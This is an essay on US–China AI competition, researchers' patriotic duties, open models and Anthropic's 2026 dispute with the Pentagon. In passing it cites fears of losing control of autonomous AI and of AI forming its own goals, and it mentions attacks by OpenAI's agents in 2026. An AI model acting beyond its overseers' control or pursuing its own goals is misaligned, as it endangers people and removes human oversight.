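Some of China's most senior computer scientists have spent three years calling for joint work on safety. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The group has met five times.

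| Meeting | Date | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Coordinated safety research and regulation |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice | September 2024 | Cooperation on safety as a "global public good" |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Red lines and AI that is safe by design |
| London | April 2026 | Joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

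Yao signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern neural networks, signed the Beijing and Venice ones. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) records that Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell signed the London statement. It warned that within a year, people with little technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that now require a state. It also mentioned the possible loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems.

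Other Chinese researchers have gone further. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and he signed that year's open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects his statements and similar ones from officials. In industry, Z.ai founder Jie Tang was among the first to sign the Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to its *Individual Signatories* list.

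These scientists are fairly close to the state, which weakens the usual objection that scientists don't speak for it. Yao helps lead China's AI safety institute alongside Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, whom the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as an important adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. People in such positions would be unlikely to keep signing statements that the leadership strongly opposed. But it is much easier for a government to tolerate a statement than to limit its own companies.

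China's leaders have recently begun to use some of the same language. Xi Jinping spoke in July 2026 about preventing a loss of control over AI. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI in an intelligence explosion might develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, but it didn't call for a slowdown. Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech, doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment as safety researchers understand it. Her reason is that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology.

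Others close to the government oppose slowing down. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). Gao would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. That exception could cover much of what worries the American signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, but also called for mandatory incident reporting.

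Trump and Xi made a small start on official cooperation in September, when they agreed to hold a dialogue about superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the next exchange was due by November. After meeting Xi that month, Trump said they had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but the status of the dialogue and the channel was still unclear in early December. So although the scientists' appeals are good evidence that an American proposal would find informed supporters in China, they are weak evidence that Beijing would accept it.

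### How China appeals to its own researchers

China's leaders also appeal to patriotism. Xi told a meeting of scientists in September 2020 that science has no borders but scientists have a motherland. The Communist Party's 2022 congress report called talent the country's primary resource. In February 2025, Xi urged private entrepreneurs, including DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng, to keep aspiring to serve their country.

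Liang's nationalism is milder. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet Waves, he said that China had grown used to building on other countries' inventions and should start contributing its own, because it could not remain a follower forever. He also said that DeepSeek's goal was AGI. He was talking about national pride and scientific ambition, and he didn't describe AGI as a way to defeat the United States. State media are more willing to treat companies as representatives of the country. In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, Chen and Gu (2026) called Moonshot's Kimi K3 model a member of the "China team".

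The government reportedly limits some researchers' travel as well as trying to persuade them. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These press reports cover particular people and companies, so they don't establish how many researchers the limits affect.

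On 16 October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the draft would cover the overseas deployment of restricted models but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. It would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The draft is evidence that Beijing, like Washington, regards some AI know-how as a strategic asset. A country might guard such an asset to win a race or to avoid depending on others.

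### The symmetry test

If American researchers must help America win, Chinese researchers might have the same duty to China. Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou reads *Situational Awareness* and agrees with its forecasts. She now believes that whoever gets superintelligence first will be able to overpower everyone else, and that the Americans intend to offer China terms only once they are clearly going to win. She has good reason to fear an American victory, whatever she thinks of her own government.

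Karp and Zamiska's argument from debt applies to the engineer in Hangzhou as well as to one in California, because the Chinese state has also paid for schools, universities and laboratories.

When researchers in both countries accept the duty, each side has more reason to believe that the other is racing. Even advocates of racing think a race between the two countries is worse than neither racing. If everyone follows the principle of helping their own side, both sides can therefore end up worse off by their own standards. The principle could still be true, since soldiers on opposite sides of a war may each have real duties. But an American who appeals to patriotism can't also treat a Chinese researcher's patriotism as simply a mistake.

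The natural reply is that only a free or legitimate state has a right to its citizens' help. Aschenbrenner fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use superintelligence to make its rule permanent, and a government with that aim would have no such right. This breaks the symmetry between American and Chinese researchers, but how it affects the argument depends on the role freedom plays in it.

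Basing the duty on freedom is coherent, but it isn't patriotism, because nationality no longer matters, just as it doesn't in the argument from consequences. An American's reason to help would disappear if the United States stopped being free.

A patriot can instead treat legitimacy as a condition, so that people owe their own country special loyalty only while it is reasonably just. Similarly, a promise to help a friend doesn't extend to helping with a robbery. Americans could then have a duty that Chinese citizens lack, but it would depend on how the American government behaved. That is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's wish to put the government in charge "regardless of the Administration". The condition also wouldn't settle much in practice, because an engineer who sincerely regards the Chinese state as legitimate would apply the same principle and go to work for it.

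### Researchers of Chinese origin in American laboratories

The symmetry test is personal for many of the people The Project would need. For its *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, MacroPolo, a research group that studied the Chinese economy, counted researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in AI. Of those at American institutions, 38 per cent came from China and 37 per cent from the United States. MacroPolo classed people by where they took their first degree, so its Chinese group includes some who have since become American citizens. The count also leaves out company researchers who no longer publish.

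In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang tracked 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had published at that year's NeurIPS. They found that 87 were still at American institutions. The sample is small and includes only researchers who were already established, so it may not predict what today's students will do.

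A secret government project would exclude many of these people. Only American citizens can normally hold a US security clearance, so a Chinese citizen who had worked in California for a decade might be unable to join. Naturalised citizens could apply, but vetting officers would probably look closely at their relatives in China. A researcher who accepted the duty to help might therefore be turned away.

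There are grounds for caution. China's 2017 intelligence law requires its citizens and organisations to assist state intelligence work, and officials could pressure a researcher's family. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. But one conviction can't show how common such theft is, or whether vetting by national origin would have prevented it.

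The Justice Department's China Initiative shows how badly such a search can go. The department launched it in November 2018 to fight economic espionage, but many cases concerned academics who had failed to disclose Chinese funding or affiliations. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, though some cases were still open. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department ended the programme in February 2022. It said its review had found no evidence that prejudice drove the prosecutions, but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

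The programme also frightened people whom nobody had accused. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which had campaigned against the programme, ran the survey, and scientists who were worried may have been more likely to respond. Thinking about leaving is also much easier than leaving, so the survey doesn't show how many would go.

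Vetting researchers to catch spies also flags innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of 1,000 researchers are passing secrets to China. If vetting catches 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else, it will catch 4 spies and flag about 50 innocent people. For most jobs, that would be far too many. It might be acceptable if one spy could copy a model that decided the balance of power, but the spy whom the vetting missed could copy it too. Aschenbrenner recommends limiting access and requiring several people to sign off, measures that would apply to that spy as well and wouldn't single out anyone by origin.

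Some researchers have already left jobs over national rivalry. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who worked on Anthropic's models, moved to Google DeepMind in 2025 and said Anthropic's statements about China accounted for about 40 per cent of his decision. His skills stayed in America, but another AI researcher named Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist. People change jobs for many reasons, but a laboratory that treats its Chinese staff as suspects gives them one more reason to work for China.

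### The dispute over open models

Aschenbrenner's demand for secrecy also puts him at odds with researchers who want to publish AI models and methods. Once a company releases a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can run and modify the model, and the company can't take it back. If American know-how is as valuable as Aschenbrenner thinks, publishing it would give rivals the same information he fears their spies will steal.

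Advocates of open models reply that keeping a model secret doesn't make it safe. In July 2026 Microsoft organised a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes its argument that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Open weights allow independent researchers to find and fix such problems. As its title suggests, the letter presents openness as a better way for America to lead, rather than rejecting national competition. Many signatories also have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips on which people run them.

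Anthropic didn't sign. Three days later Amodei warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks and that authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than America's. He called for a crackdown on the industrial-scale copying of models' outputs, but said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it also has a commercial interest.

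Chinese companies have been giving away some of their best models, even to Americans, which seems inconsistent with the fear of arming rivals. Liang argued in his 2024 interview that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when technology is changing quickly, and that publishing helps attract talented people. Kendra Schaefer, a technology policy analyst who also contributed to DigiChina's forum, sees a strategic motive too, because developers around the world may come to depend on Chinese technology if the United States offers no cheap, open alternative. She adds that Chinese companies may eventually stop giving models away because of rising costs and safety risks.

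The strength of Aschenbrenner's case depends on what a researcher publishes. The weights of a model that can carry out advanced cyberattacks would immediately help any hostile government, so his case is strong there. It is weak for a method of detecting when a model is deceiving its users, because if Chinese laboratories are only months behind, Americans are safer when those laboratories have the method too.

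## What a researcher owes the state

A researcher who believes China is racing to build AGI, and would much rather America won, might still ask why she personally has to help. Patriotism gives her a reason only if a country can make special moral demands on its citizens, and philosophers disagree about whether it can.

### Three views of patriotism

Alasdair MacIntyre defended patriotism in a 1984 lecture, *Is Patriotism a Virtue?* He argued that people learn morality from a particular community and need that community's support to remain moral, so anyone who treats loyalty to it as optional weakens the basis of their own morality. He accepted that a patriot may have to support their country in a conflict even if its victory would be worse for humanity. He called patriotism a permanent source of moral danger and didn't think anyone could rebut that charge.

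On this view, an American researcher could have a duty to help her country win the race even if she expected the rest of the world to be worse off as a result. But MacIntyre's patriot is loyal to the nation as a project that runs through generations, and this loyalty can mean opposing its government. His example was Adam von Trott, a German diplomat who joined the conspiracy against Hitler for Germany's sake. MacIntyre also had a low opinion of modern states, and later compared dying for one to dying for the telephone company. It is hard to derive a duty to join a classified government project from these views.

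Martha Nussbaum took nearly the opposite position in *Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism* (1994). She argued that nationality is morally irrelevant and that people owe their first allegiance to humanity. She still thought they could give extra care to their own children or country, because that is usually the most sensible way to do good. A researcher who agreed with her would help America win only if that was best for everyone, and might help another country for the same reason. Nussbaum later defended a form of patriotism that supports justice abroad as well as at home.

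Most people probably believe something in between. Stephen Nathanson, who calls his version moderate patriotism, thinks people may care more about their own country than about others if the country deserves it and they respect the rights of outsiders. A father may spend his money on his own children and not his neighbour's, but he may not speed past the neighbour's children to get his own to school on time. Similarly, a moderate patriot could have good reason to leave an advertising company for a defence laboratory, but she would find it much harder to justify building something that might kill people in every country, most of whom have no say. She would have to believe that her work made them safer too, so her duty would depend on whether an American win is good for the world.

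### Whether engineers owe this particular work

In *The Technological Republic*, Karp and Zamiska argue from the history of Silicon Valley that its engineers owe the country a debt. For a time after the Second World War, all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles came from Santa Clara County. The Air Force supported the research behind Joseph Licklider's 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, which described how people and intelligent computers might work together. Karp and Zamiska conclude that the "engineering elite" has an "affirmative obligation" to take part in the country's defence.

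But a person who confers a benefit doesn't usually get to choose the repayment, especially if nobody asked for the benefit. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a public-address system and take turns entertaining the street for a day. He thought that enjoying the broadcasts from your window doesn't oblige you to take a turn. Defenders of a duty based on fairness reply that national defence is different because everybody needs it and nobody can opt out. That is a good argument for paying taxes, but it doesn't explain why an engineer would owe AGI research when a nurse with the same schooling owes nothing comparable.

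Several critics raised related objections when Palantir published its summary of the book in April 2026. Brown (2026), in *This Big Tech Firm Wants To Reinstate the Draft*, called the idea of repaying the country through defence work "an amazing distortion of how a liberal society should work". She doubted that technology companies owed Americans anything beyond the goods and services people pay for. Her doubt goes too far if public money paid for much of the research those companies used. Deseret News (2026) accepted that Silicon Valley owes the country a huge debt, but pointed out that the country had regulated it lightly despite known harms. On that account, a company might repay more by reducing those harms than by building weapons.

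Others dispute the claim that the industry abandoned the state. Every large technology company works with the US government, according to Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026), and together they hold tens of billions of dollars in military contracts. Forever Wars' *The Tech Oligarch's Republic*, which responds to Palantir's summary and not to the book, argues that the term "Silicon Valley" obscures a labour dispute between executives, who have mostly been willing to sell to the Pentagon, and the engineers who object, whom Palantir wants to shame. The distinction matters for the debt argument because the companies and their shareholders received most of the money, so an engineer who joined last year may owe much less.

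Karp and Zamiska's best reply is that Silicon Valley could not have risen without individual rights, which took their modern form in the West and need defending. They admit that mixing business with national purpose makes people uneasy, but answer that "purity comes at a cost". If every scrupulous engineer avoids the military, less scrupulous ones will build its systems. This is a good reason for some engineers to do defence work, but the argument about rights also gives them grounds to refuse some of it. Karp and Zamiska describe these rights as protection "against state encroachment", so an engineer who won't help the government spy on its citizens could reasonably say she is defending the rights she owes the country for.

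The debt is also hard to assign to one country, because other governments paid to educate many of the researchers in American laboratories. These researchers may owe the United States something for the benefits of living there, but so may every other immigrant. Canada has a claim as well, because a Canadian research institute funded Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks from 2004, when few others were interested. Much of the laboratories' money is also foreign. SoftBank, a Japanese company, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, have invested in OpenAI. If benefits create duties of this kind, many researchers have conflicting duties to several countries.

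### The free world or humanity

The argument from consequences avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on who paid for what, but its critics say it misdescribes the danger. Gideon Futerman's *Against Aschenbrenner* contrasts two kinds of securitisation. The national kind aims to protect the country from a rival, while the alternative aims to protect humanity from the technology itself and so favours mutual restraint over military strength.

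Futerman relies on research by the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied attempts since the 1940s to make governments treat dangers such as nuclear weapons and climate change as threats to everyone. Sears found that when those attempts failed, the great powers had put national security first. Efforts on the ozone hole, biological weapons and nuclear proliferation did better. Futerman thinks Aschenbrenner is repeating the pattern behind the failures, and counts 31 uses of "national security" and 6 of "humanity" in Aschenbrenner's series.

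The word count shows what Aschenbrenner emphasizes, but not that he is wrong. Sears's cases are more useful, though there are only about ten and the causation could run the other way, since governments may talk about national security most when cooperation is already difficult. Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer was fairly cheap and gave nobody a military advantage, whereas superintelligence might give its owner an enormous one. Still, scientists helped persuade governments about the ozone hole, so how researchers describe AI to officials could matter as well as what they build.

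AI ethics scholars had made similar objections before Aschenbrenner wrote. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes caution look like weakness and encourages other countries to start racing. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, has argued that American technology companies use competition with China to resist regulation at home. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object to the goal of building AGI. They argued in 2024 that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do everything, and should build tools for defined purposes instead. General-purpose systems have since become much more capable, which makes AGI harder to dismiss as a fantasy, but the problem of testing them remains.

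Other readers were much more favourable to Aschenbrenner. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI and describes him as a friend, called the series "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read" in a blog post also titled *Situational Awareness*. When a commenter objected that nobody knew how to align a superintelligence, Aaronson agreed that Aschenbrenner had only "pretty weak rebuttals". But he thought AI that helps bad people destroy the world might become realistic decades before AI that decides to do so by itself.

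If Aaronson is right about which danger comes first, helping a democracy stay ahead could be the more urgent task even for someone who expects a loss of control eventually. The attacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026 are evidence against a gap of decades between the two dangers, so a researcher can no longer treat loss of control as a problem for the next generation. The attacks don't show that the two dangers will arrive together.

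### Authority over the technology and over the researcher

An elected government would need a law to claim a particular researcher's labour. The US Supreme Court upheld conscription in 1918, but a draft requires an act of Congress, and American draft laws have made exceptions for conscientious objectors. No such law covers AI researchers. Palantir's manifesto calls for national service as "a universal duty". That would spread the burden across the population, so it gives little support to a special duty for a few hundred people with rare skills.

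In practice, the dispute has mostly been about whether employees and companies may refuse particular uses of their work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees, including dozens of senior engineers, signed an open letter against Project Maven, which used AI to help analyse military surveillance imagery, as Quillette recounts. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon found other suppliers, so the protesters' refusal to take part left the decision with the government.

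In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote at the time that democracies should lead in AI development. Liberties says Google had gone back to seeking Pentagon contracts as soon as the protests faded. An employee who joined because of the pledge could still leave, but she couldn't take back the work she had already done for the company.

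Anthropic came under more pressure when it refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026. It already supplied its Claude models to the military but prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, gives the sequence of events. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 27 February, and Anthropic refused a day early. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude presented a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days.

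Hegseth had also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own companies to stand with Anthropic and refuse to permit domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. They feared that the government would win by persuading each company that its competitors were about to give in. OpenAI and xAI did reach agreements with the Pentagon.

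Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that the government considered Anthropic's restrictions unnecessary because law and military policy already covered those uses. The government also has a good argument from democratic control. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and commanders need to know that a system will work during an operation even if its supplier disapproves. But this is mainly an argument for buying from someone else. The designation went further by treating an American company's refusal as a security threat. Forever Wars reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, so the government evidently didn't regard all of the company's products as too dangerous.

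The courts have split, partly because Hegseth made the two designations under different laws. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that Rita Lin, a judge in California, blocked one designation in March and ruled in August that it was "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

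On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and by late November the court had not decided whether to do so. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

These rulings concern government purchasing, so neither outcome would oblige an Anthropic employee to build anything. But the dispute makes it harder to defend Aschenbrenner's wish to put any administration in charge. A researcher who joined The Project on those terms would have to leave decisions about surveillance of Americans to whoever held office. In *America's Discontent with Democracy*, a sympathetic review of Karp and Zamiska's book, Dessauer says the book does not settle when refusing to cooperate with the government is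 itself patriotic. He mentions Henry David Thoreau, who opposed the Mexican-American War, alongside the technology workers who protest military contracts.

An appeal to democracy should also take account of what voters want. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that favours American leadership in AI, surveyed 3,128 American adults in spring 2025. Eighty per cent preferred to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing those rules. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. Sixty-four per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible.

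Neither survey asked people to choose between safety rules and losing to China, and the answers might have been more evenly split if it had. Most people in the Gallup survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But it would be hard to argue from these results that researchers owe it to the public to develop AI as fast as possible.

### The scientists of the Manhattan Project

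Both sides of this argument cite the scientists who built the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner compares his circle to Leo Szilard, Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller. Karp and Zamiska admire Oppenheimer's generation for putting science at the service of American democracy. Futerman replies that Szilard and Oppenheimer later tried to control what they had helped create, and failed.

Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. In the summer of 1945, after Germany had surrendered, Szilard organised a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had learned the detailed terms of surrender and refused them. Seventy scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed it, but it didn't reach Truman before the attack on Hiroshima.

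Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944 because he feared a German bomb. He left at the end of that year, after learning that Germany had abandoned its project. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Most of them stayed, and in a 1985 essay Rotblat recalled that some wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

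These cases fit the argument from consequences better than the argument from debt. Szilard became an American citizen only in 1943, and Rotblat never did. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that achieved the first controlled chain reaction in 1942. They had good reasons to help the United States, but the main one was fear of Hitler. Rotblat's example suggests that a researcher who joins because of a rival's project should keep checking whether the rival still has one. But those who stayed weren't necessarily wrong, since the war with Japan gave them another reason to continue.

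The comparison with AI is weak in several ways. The United States was already at war with Germany, whereas it is at peace with China. Allied investigators could follow their armies into Europe and read captured German papers, but nobody can search Chinese laboratories like that, so an AI researcher may never learn what Rotblat learned. The government also owned the bomb from the start. Most AI researchers work for private companies that sell their current models while developing better ones, so the researchers share responsibility for how people use the models now as well as in a future war.

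Some of the physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their colleagues calculated before the first test that it almost certainly wouldn't. AI researchers don't yet have a comparable way to check for the worst outcome. A commenter on Aaronson's post asked whether anyone would have wanted a nuclear arms race if the physicists' calculation had come out the other way.
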